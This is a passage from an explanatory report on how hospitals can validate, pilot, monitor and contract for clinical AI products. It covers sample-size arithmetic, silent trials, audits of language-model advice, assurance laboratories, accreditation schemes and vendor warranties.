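Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a model for detecting fractures in hip X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, pain and similar factors, as well as the scanner type and urgency of their X-rays, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model's predictions had apparently depended more on the hospital's routines than on the bones in the images. Another model, which predicted deaths from Covid-19, varied so much in performance across 24 groups of patients that a new hospital could expect an AUROC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87.

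Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation with local tests. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also recommend local tests, but they want more studies that cover many hospitals as well. Their advice is more useful to a buyer, because a hospital cannot try out twenty infection alerts but can use good outside studies to choose the two worth testing.

### Writing down the claim and replaying old records

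The vendor of the hypothetical infection alert claims 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The hospital first restates this as a claim its own records could disprove: on adult general wards, the current version flags at least 90% of patients who develop a serious infection, does so before a doctor orders antibiotics, and leaves at least 90% of other patients unflagged. The alert must come before the antibiotics order because even a correct alert is useless once treatment has started.

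The hospital also sets a pass mark, the worst result it would accept. This could be less strict than the vendor's claim, say 80% sensitivity and no more than seven alerts for each true case. The hospital should set it before anyone sees a result, since a committee that has spent months on a product can easily talk itself into accepting 74%. It must also decide how to determine which patients were infected. Having two clinicians read each record without seeing the alert's output takes longer than searching billing codes, but it is more accurate because the codes are often wrong.

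Next, the hospital runs the product on past records. This puts no patient at risk, and the hospital already knows how each stay ended. It feeds in each stay hour by hour, so the product receives only what staff knew at the time. Timing errors usually make the product look better than it is. If a blood test result is recorded under the time the nurse took the sample instead of the time the laboratory reported it, the product receives the result hours early.

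### How many patients a test needs

A sensitivity measured on a handful of infected patients could be far from the true one. The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity *S* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) ÷ *d*²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246, infected patients. Uninfected patients don't count toward this total because sensitivity is the share of infected patients the product detects. If 7% of patients have an infection, the hospital needs the records of roughly 3,500 patients to find 246 cases. If 2% do, it needs about 12,300. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, here the infected patients, which would give a margin of 6 to 8 percentage points.

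A large hospital may have enough old records to test a product on site. A hospital with 10,000 suitable admissions a year and 2% prevalence would need about 15 months of records.

A hospital needs fewer cases to catch a badly wrong claim than a slightly wrong one. Suppose it checks 50 infected patients and rejects the vendor's claim of 90% sensitivity if the alert misses ten or more. An alert as good as claimed would fail this test only about 2.5% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 70% would fail about 96% of the time. But an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would still pass more than four times out of ten, so 50 cases are too few to reliably distinguish it from one that meets the claim.

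### The silent trial and the alert threshold

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the product on live data but hides the output from the staff treating the patients. This can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as laboratory results that reach the software two hours late or a ward that still records temperatures on paper. In three months the hospital would see about 2,500 patients and 50 infections, enough for the rougher test.

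The silent trial is the hospital's best chance to measure the alert's accuracy. Once nurses can see the alerts, they may treat a patient early enough to prevent a serious infection, which would make a correct alert look like a false one. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, so a good result doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit.

Youssef and colleagues suggest using data from the silent trial to adjust the model to the hospital. This may well improve the model, but the adjusted model is a new version that the hospital needs to test on new patients. If the product has FDA clearance, the maker also has to check whether the change requires another review.

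The hospital can now choose the alert threshold. The table below shows three settings for the hypothetical alert, assuming 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have an infection.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infections missed | Alerts a day | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 80% | 10 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Vendor's setting | 90% | 90% | 20 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
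| High threshold | 75% | 96% | 50 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The low threshold finds ten more infections than the vendor's setting but raises 980 more false alarms. Whether the extra infections found justify the extra alarms depends on how many nurses are on duty and how long each check takes, so the vendor cannot decide this for the hospital. On these figures, only the vendor's setting meets the pass mark. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of patients and measure the result on another, because a threshold usually looks better on the patients used to choose it than it will on others.

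### Checking groups of patients

An alert can work well overall and still fail a particular group of patients. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), warns that algorithms trained on historically skewed data have underestimated risk in patients who are not white. These patients then get fewer alerts and later treatment. AHRQ advises hospitals to look at results for subgroups before buying.

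Few hospitals can measure an alert's sensitivity precisely for each patient group. If a group makes up a tenth of patients and 2% of its members have an infection, the hospital would need a total of 123,000 patients to find 246 cases in that group. If the alert catches 20 of only 25 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. A local check of this size can detect a very large gap between groups but cannot show that the alert works equally well for them, so the hospital should also ask the vendor for subgroup results from larger studies.

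### The first users and the stopping rule

After the silent trial, the hospital shows the alerts to a few staff. WakeMed in North Carolina starts with small pilots among "engaged clinicians", according to *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. These clinicians are likely to report problems, but they may also check the output more carefully than their colleagues will. A pilot should therefore include at least one ward where nobody asked for the product.

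Joyce and colleagues recommend that a hospital decide in advance which results would make it pause or switch off a tool, and how staff would work without it. For the infection alert, the rule might be to stop if a patient comes to serious harm after a nurse relied on the absence of an alert, or if the tool gives more than ten alerts per true case over a month. The plan should name the person who can stop the product. The doctor who championed a product is a poor choice to decide whether it has failed, and Joyce and colleagues would keep the team that installs a tool separate, where possible, from the team that oversees it.

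### Monitoring and updates

A hospital needs to retest a product that has already passed its tests, because a model can lose calibration even when its software hasn't changed. This happened to EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report that it also happened to models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, which increasingly overestimated the risk between 2003 and 2012 as the condition became rarer.

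When the vendor changes the software, Joyce and colleagues want the hospital to consider a new review. The hospital can do this by keeping a few hundred local cases that the vendor has never seen and running each new version on them before it goes live. Between updates, it can compare the alert's results with the figures in the vendor's sales material, as AHRQ advises. This check needs to include some unflagged patients, because staff complain mostly about false alarms and their complaints seldom reveal a missed infection.

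### Products built on language models

The same steps apply to the AI assistant that the vendor sells with the alert, but the measurements change. The assistant writes advice in free text, so there is no threshold to set and often no single right answer. Clinicians have to judge what it writes. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven AI systems, showed that they have to judge more than the final conclusion.

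Chen and colleagues took 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American one and 108 written cases from a public benchmark. They divided each case into stages. At every stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatment and discharge. When the timing of a piece of evidence was uncertain, the researchers released it at the latest plausible date, so that any mistake would withhold information rather than leak it. An AI judge rated all the decisions for potential harm. Three clinicians then rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

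In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. A system could, for example, fail to give a heart patient an anti-clotting drug on the first day and still name the right disease at discharge. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. Systems with higher diagnostic scores were also not always safer. Google's Gemma 3 reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but its successful runs more often included a potentially harmful decision.

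The 55.2% rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 67%. The rate on the American records was higher, at 76.2%, but it covers only four systems that the researchers could run themselves, because data rules prevented them from testing GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's model on those records. The harm was also potential, since no patient received the advice. Doctors also make harmful decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis, and the audit did not rate the treating doctors, so it does not show whether the AI systems were worse.

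A hospital can repeat the method with its own discharge records and have its clinicians set the standard for harm. They will need to discuss that standard first, because when ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors for potential harm, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. An AI judge would save time, but the one in this audit rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. A hospital that relied on the judge alone might reject a usable product.

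Chen and colleagues also tested how systems respond when a person objects to their decisions. Simply telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of errors, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But new potentially unsafe decisions followed within the next two stages after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the simple instructions to reconsider. If a vendor's safety claim depends on a doctor who can overrule the assistant, the local test should include that doctor and continue for several decisions after each correction.

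### Utah's prescribing pilot

A one-year pilot in Utah is a public example of staged release. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with physicians reviewing the AI's decisions in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults send photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance, and it cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

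In the first stage of Utah's acne prescription pilot, a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself up to the 500th, and physicians review each one afterwards. In the last stage, they review a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, also ends the second stage at the 500th prescription, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that this stage covers about 500 further patients.

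The 3/*n* rule for clean results gives the rarest error that each stage would probably reveal. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see and, in the last stage, check 20 prescriptions a week.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once | When a physician sees the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | Before the patient gets the drug |
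| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.75%, or 1 in 133 | After the AI has issued the prescription |
| Weekly sample | 200 in ten weeks | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 | Afterwards, and only if the sample includes it |

If the second stage covers 500 prescriptions, its limit is 0.6%. An error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed in the first two stages, and would have about a 2% chance of appearing in any one weekly sample. This level of checking may be acceptable for an AI that prescribes creams for mild acne, but it would be far too weak for one that prescribes blood thinners. A hospital should therefore set the length of each stage by the harm a missed error could do.

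Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, physicians would object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Whether that is a lot depends on how often physicians disagree with one another about acne. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish both disagreement rates, along with the results that qualified them for each new phase. Hospitals could borrow both ideas. A product should move to the next stage only after meeting a pass mark, not simply after reaching its hundredth patient.

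The physicians overseeing the AI in the pilot include Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, so people with ties to the company are judging its product. A hospital can avoid this weakness by appointing its own reviewers. Buyers elsewhere also should not treat the pilot as proof of safety, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that its agreements with companies are not endorsements of their technology.

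### How many hospitals test their AI

The main objection to all this is that most hospitals lack the staff. National figures come from a survey of American hospitals between April and September 2024, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed for the federal government. Predictive AI, in this survey, means models that classify patients or give them a risk score. Among hospitals that used it, the shares that carried out each check were:

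| Check | On at least some models | On all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

The share that tested all or most models for accuracy had risen from 63% a year earlier, and the share that tested for bias had risen from 44%. This is better than the objection implies, but the survey probably overstates how much hospitals know about their products. Only about half the hospitals replied. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, and 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy. A quick look at 30 records and a six-month silent trial both count as evaluations.

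Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey to count how many of the three checks each hospital carried out on most or all of its predictive models. Of the hospitals that used such models, 46.7% carried out all three and 32.6% carried out none. More than a quarter of those that carried out none were already using generative AI in their record systems, even though generative products are harder to test than predictive models.

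Chang and colleagues found that larger, urban and system-owned hospitals were more likely to test AI for accuracy and bias on their own data. Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all, with 37% using it compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a system.

### What a review costs

Much of the cost is clinicians' time. If they spent ten minutes reading each of the 12,300 records in the infection test, the work would take 2,050 hours, about a year for one full-time person. They could read only the records of patients whose doctors had ordered a blood culture or antibiotics. If that was one patient in ten, the work would fall to 205 hours. But they would miss infections that nobody suspected, which are the ones the hospital most wants the alert to find.

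Testing a language model can take longer. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, clinicians gave 4,116 ratings for the sampled runs. At five minutes each, those ratings would take 343 hours, not counting the time senior physicians spent settling any disagreements. There is also paperwork. Bryan Health, as described by Joyce and colleagues, has five groups for clinical, technical, legal, quality and data questions, and each group has its own list of 12 questions about a proposed tool.

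A small hospital cannot fully solve the problem with money, because it has too few patients. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published research, found that limited and poor-quality data make tests of predictive models in rural areas less robust. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and 2% prevalence has 20 infected patients annually, so it would need more than 12 years to collect 246. If the alert caught 16 of the first 20, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

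With 980 uninfected patients, the same hospital could measure specificity to within about 2 percentage points in a year, and running the product silently for a few weeks would probably reveal a broken data connection. The objection therefore justifies excusing small hospitals from some measurements, but not from all testing. A small hospital can check the connection and the number of alerts itself, and get its evidence on missed infections from elsewhere.

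### Making local testing affordable

One remedy is to concentrate testing where mistakes would do the most harm. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through several rounds of validation, while a scheduling assistant gets a lighter review. Joyce and colleagues would similarly let hospitals monitor low-risk tools through user feedback and occasional reviews.

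The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) advises leaders to set up oversight early and involve several professions in it. That would help a hospital that has the necessary staff but has not organised them. A 20-bed hospital without a data analyst needs outside help, which could include pooled testing with other hospitals.

Joyce and colleagues propose that hospitals use learning networks and registries to share what they find. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain radiology tools, reports back to each hospital and is used to look for problems across all of them. A fault that shows up once a year in one hospital might show up every week in a registry of 50. Hospitals may be reluctant to report errors that a patient's lawyer could use, so Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers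 to consider legal protection for those that share safety data. They also want policymakers to give poorer health systems technical support, and to consider using Medicare's quality measures to reward hospitals that manage AI risks well.

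## The case for shared independent testing and accreditation

Hospitals could share the work of testing a product before they buy it, and share what they learn afterwards. Supporters argue that one competent outside test that buyers pay for jointly is better evidence than thousands of weak local ones. Joyce and colleagues write that many health systems lack the expertise and information to anticipate all the ways clinical AI could harm patients, so many local tests would probably be weak.

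Shared testing could save hospitals a lot of work. If one laboratory did the 2,050 hours of record reading for the hypothetical infection alert on behalf of 500 hospitals, each hospital's share would be about four hours. If each hospital paid for 20 hours, the laboratory could read five times as many records and find about 1,230 infected patients instead of 246. That would reduce the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% from 5 percentage points to about 2. A group that made up a tenth of the patients would have about 123 infections, enough to measure the alert's sensitivity for that group to within 7 points. A single hospital with 10,000 suitable admissions a year would need six years to collect enough records for this larger test.

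### How an assurance laboratory works

An assurance laboratory tests AI products for many buyers and reports the results. Health systems supply past records with identifying details removed, and the vendor supplies the finished product. The laboratory runs the product on the records and compares its output with what clinicians have established about each patient.

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes one such arrangement, which began in 2025. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, gave data to the company BeeKeeperAI for testing heart-failure algorithms from different vendors. Each algorithm runs on the data inside a secure computing environment. If the vendor never receives the records, patients keep their privacy and the vendor cannot train its product on the test cases.

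Some testers have no data of their own. Citadel AI, for example, tests with data sets that its customers prepare, according to the Coalition for Health AI's profile *Citadel AI*. When the customer is a vendor, a buyer should ask how the vendor chose the test cases.

Nobody has settled who should pay for shared testing. A vendor can pay for its own test, but the laboratory then depends on the companies it judges. Hospitals can fund the laboratory through subscriptions, but those that don't subscribe can still read any results it publishes. In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met to discuss its plans for laboratories. Fierce Healthcare reports that they were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the findings.

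CHAI planned to make the results public, according to its *Building Trust in Health AI*. Publication matters because a vendor that can hide its failures can keep trying until it passes. If a vendor claims that its alert catches 90% of infections but it really catches 80%, the alert has about a 44% chance of passing the 50-patient test. If the vendor went to three laboratories with different patients and showed buyers only the best result, it would have an 83% chance of a pass.

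UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation and Reassessment* explains how a vendor can respond when its product does badly in testing by the school's AI Assurance Lab. The lab's report covers clinically important errors and omissions, patterns of failure and the limits of the assessment. The vendor may correct factual mistakes in a draft of the report but has no say over the criteria or the clinical ratings. It can then address the product's faults and request more testing. A retest should use new patients, because a vendor that knows which cases its product failed can fix those without improving the product for anyone else.

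Because a laboratory cannot take a failed product off the market, its findings protect patients only if buyers ask for the report and act on it.

### The Coalition for Health AI's abandoned network

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, wanted about 30 laboratories to cover the country's regions and populations. According to CHAI, the draft rules for the laboratories followed ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, and required them to disclose conflicts of interest.

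Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed in early 2025. CHAI had expected clinicians to want testing before purchase most, but found more demand for help monitoring products already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told Anderson it was spending millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. CHAI then turned to companies that help hospitals manage their own AI, such as Signal1, whose software tracks a hospital's tools. Such software can be useful, but each hospital still has to do its own checking. The hospital's costs are also a reason to share the work of monitoring, and they don't show that shared testing before purchase would fail.

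The BeeKeeperAI arrangement continued after the change of plan, but Fierce Healthcare's long history of the project mentions no published test result for any product. In an interview with Hughes (2026), *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Anderson still says a lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy. The interview discusses state "sandboxes", programmes that let companies try out products under supervision, as one way to get that proof.

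CHAI's badge is also easy to misread, because it went to companies that test or manage AI, not to the AI products that hospitals buy. The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) allows certified laboratories to use the mark only in announcements of their status and on reports of testing within their accredited scope. In February 2026, a Signal1 representative told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified. A buyer who sees "CHAI certified" in sales material should ask what CHAI certified and when.

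### Accreditation of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, partnered with CHAI in June 2025, aiming to bring guidance on AI to more than 80% of the country's health-care organisations, according to Joint Commission (2025). In September they released non-binding guidance on governance, privacy, data security, safety reporting and bias, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

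In 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. It covers whether a hospital has sound arrangements for choosing, monitoring and managing AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification does not cover the quality of individual products or whether a particular use is appropriate.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The vendor of an infection alert used there could truthfully advertise that it supplies a Joint Commission-certified health system. Another hospital might think the Joint Commission had approved the alert, though it would never have tested it. The certificate does suggest that the group monitors its AI, so a buyer could reasonably ask the group for its results on the alert.

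Two other organisations, URAC and the Consumer Technology Association, announced certification programmes in late 2025. Fierce Healthcare describes these as ways for providers and developers to align their practices with technical and ethical standards, but a developer with good practices can still make a product that misses infections.

The American Heart Association offers something closer to CHAI's original plan. It works with the company Dandelion Health to evaluate the performance, safety and impact of AI for heart disease and stroke. This tests the product, but a hospital would still need to see the full report to know which patients the test covered.

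### The NHS list of ambient scribes

On 16 January 2026, NHS England opened a national registry of companies that sell ambient scribes. It began with 19 suppliers and had 23 by late April, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026).

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) requires a supplier to submit its security and data-protection assessment, evidence of benefit in the NHS, its prices, and a document on accuracy and bias. The supplier must also sign a declaration about what the product can do. A procurement team checks that the application is complete and reviews the supplier's own demonstration videos, each up to three minutes long. The team shares the documents with NHS buyers but does not measure how often the product makes mistakes.

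In *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), NHS England urges hospitals to take advantage of the registry, though it calls the list self-certified and leaves each NHS body to buy under its own rules. The announcement cites a study of one scribe at nine London sites, covering more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These results from a shared evaluation are useful, but they measure time rather than errors, and they come from one tool, so the other suppliers on the list cannot claim them.

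AI scribes' errors do reach patients. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports cases collected by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. In another, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. These cases do not show how common such errors are. A shared laboratory could measure this by playing the same recorded consultations to every scribe and having clinicians check the notes.

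Device regulators will not fill this gap for every scribe. On 29 July 2026, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance that treats scribes as medical devices if they support diagnosis or treatment, but excludes some that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them.

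NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) reminds hospitals that they remain responsible for using scribes safely. The letter tells them to seek contracts that let them monitor performance and deal with changes whenever the supplier updates its AI model.

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, goes further than the registry by judging named products. It has recommended five AI tools that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*. NICE reviews evidence but does not test products on its own set of cases, so its advice depends on the quality of existing studies.

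### ECRI's work on monitoring after purchase

On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices over time where clinicians use them. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. The details of the contract come from Schabacker's remarks, not from the FDA.

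ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. But staff seldom report infections for which the product raised no alert. Regular measurement across many hospitals could reveal these missed infections, provided it includes patients without alerts.

A vendor cannot cite the method as evidence for a product until the method exists. Schabacker advises buyers to ask who else uses a device, whether those users work in settings like their own, and whether anyone independent has assessed it.

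### What each badge covers

| Scheme | What it checks | What a buyer still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| BeeKeeperAI, American Heart Association and UMass Chan tests | The product | Whether the tested version and patients match the buyer's |
| CHAI's former certification | The company that tests or manages AI | How well any clinical product performs |
| Joint Commission certification | The hospital's own governance | How well any clinical product performs |
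| URAC and Consumer Technology Association programmes | The organisation's practices | How well any clinical product performs |
| NHS England's scribe registry | The vendor's paperwork | How often the scribe makes serious errors |
| NICE recommendations | The evidence on named products | How the product works with local staff and equipment |
| ECRI's planned monitoring | The product in use | Everything, until ECRI reports results |

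### Who pays the tester

Critics doubt that these testers are independent. Fierce Healthcare reported that CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged it $1.25 million. Some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. A university hospital that runs a laboratory may also sell AI or own part of a company that does, and rival vendors may not want to give the hospital their software.

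Supporters can point out that ISO 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial and that Citadel AI states it owns no stake in its customers' AI products. But a laboratory with no stake in a product still wants repeat business, and one that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient laboratory, as could happen with Europe's notified bodies. Evidence is needed to show whether financial ties change results, but buyers could reduce the risk by paying for the tests themselves, choosing the laboratory and insisting that it publish every result.

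### Small companies and the US government

Opponents also fear that large companies would use shared testing to keep out small ones. The investment firm a16z argued that CHAI's leaders came from established organisations such as Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, which could gain control over who enters the market. In 2024, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against handing its work to groups that excluded small businesses from their governance.

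Shared testing could harm small companies if one organisation runs the only test that hospitals accept. But small companies already face high costs without it, because each hospital may demand its own pilot and questionnaire. A startup with a good product and no famous customers could gain a lot from one respected test if it can afford the fees, it has a choice of laboratories, and larger rivals did not write the criteria alone.

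The government's position changed with the administration. Under President Biden, two senior health officials were nonvoting members of CHAI's board until July 2024, and the health department promoted a national network. In October 2025, under President Trump, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories they could not hold accountable. O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the dispute, though Anderson says no health-care providers did.

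O'Neill and Makary's point about accountability is a good argument against letting a private group decide which products may be sold, but a much weaker one against a voluntary test that hospitals pay for and can ignore. The FDA's contract with ECRI also suggests that the government will accept outside help with evaluation when the regulator stays in charge. Without public money, however, someone else would have to pay for small and rural hospitals to have access.

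### Patients who differ from the pool

Even an honest and well-funded laboratory may test a product on patients unlike the buyer's. BeeKeeperAI's tests use nationally representative data but cannot provide local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. Records from medical schools in New York and Atlanta may cover a varied population but cannot show how nurses at a 20-bed rural hospital record temperatures.

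An average can hide differences between hospitals. Suppose half the infected patients in a laboratory's test data come from hospitals where the alert catches 92% of infections, and half from hospitals where it catches 70%. The laboratory would report a sensitivity of 81%. A hospital that requires at least 80% would accept the alert, even if its patients and records resembled those of the second group.

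The laboratory can reduce this problem by publishing results for each site, with a description of the site's patients and how staff record their care. The buyer can then look for the sites most like its own, and limit its testing to the data connection, the number of alerts and the nurses' response to them.

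## The case for holding vendors legally to their claims

Vendors could lose far more by exaggerating in a contract than in a brochure. Supporters of legal liability therefore want vendors to put their safety claims in contracts and pay when a claim proves false. Government agencies and injured patients can also bring cases, though usually only after a product has been in use for some time.

Most sales claims don't have that force. Software contracts commonly contain an "entire agreement" clause, which means that only the promises in the contract count. Suppose the maker of the invented infection alert tells a hospital's AI committee that the product catches 90% of infections, but the contract promises only that the software will work "substantially as described in the documentation". If the alert then catches 70%, the hospital may have no legal claim.

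### Rewriting a sales claim as a warranty

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, with a remedy if it isn't. "Catches 90% of infections" would make a poor one, because the vendor could later dispute which patients, which infections and which version it meant. The hospital could replace the sentence with this term:

> Each version of the alert will flag at least 90% of patients with a serious infection before a clinician orders antibiotics. The hospital will test each version on the records of 250 infected adults from its general wards. Two clinicians who cannot see the alerts will decide who had an infection, using the definition in Schedule 1. If a version misses 36 or more of the 250, the vendor will charge no fees until it supplies a version that passes. If it has not done so within 60 days, the hospital may end the contract and recover the past year's fees.

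The limit is 36 missed patients rather than 25 because an alert that really catches 90% will sometimes miss more than 25 by chance. It would fail the test, by missing 36 or more, about 2% of the time, while an alert that catches only 80% would fail about 99% of the time. A second term could limit false alarms, since a vendor could otherwise pass by lowering the threshold until the alert flagged almost everyone.

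The hospital learns something about the product from whether the vendor accepts this term, even if the hospital never enforces it. If a failure would cost the vendor $500,000 in fees, a vendor with a 90% alert would lose about $10,000 on average by signing, and one with an 80% alert about $495,000. A vendor that knows its product is weak therefore has a strong reason to refuse. Willingness to sign is weaker evidence when the vendor has never tested the product elsewhere or could not afford to pay.

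Vendors can fairly object that they do not control the hospital's data. If laboratory results reach the software two hours late, even a good alert will fail. The contract can exclude failures caused by the hospital's systems, provided the vendor has to show the cause from the logs.

### Terms that make the warranty usable

The hospital also needs ways to find out about a breach and act on it. Besides the facts it asked the vendor to disclose, the contract should cover:

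| Term | What it would require for the infection alert | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Access to the logs, and permission to test the alert and share the results | The vendor could stop the hospital from measuring its sensitivity |
| Notice of model changes | Thirty days' notice of a new version, with its test results | Nurses could be using a version that nobody at the hospital has tested |
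| Incident reporting | Prompt notice when any customer reports serious harm or a dangerous fault | The hospital might learn of a fault only from its own patients |
| Exit rights | The right to leave after a breach, with the hospital's data and no fee | The hospital could go on paying for software it has switched off |

A vendor's standard contract may undo much of this by assigning every clinical decision, and the blame for it, to the clinician. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

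Clinicians should answer only for decisions they can make. A nurse can examine a patient and decide that an alert is false, but cannot respond to an alert that never appeared. The hospital should therefore strike out any clause that makes clinicians responsible for the product's own errors. It should also check the contract for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages. A hospital that indemnifies the vendor could have to pay for a fault in the vendor's software. Many contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees, which may be far less than the cost of one serious injury.

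### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

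In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement. His office called the company's claims deceptive in its press release, but it described its investigation's findings more cautiously, saying that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. It did not publish its own error rate.

Pieces paid no financial penalty, but it signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to behave in certain ways without admitting that it broke the law. When Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must now explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) notes that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers how its products could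 lead to harm.

The company denied wrongdoing and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement lasts five years, and that the state can rescind it after one.

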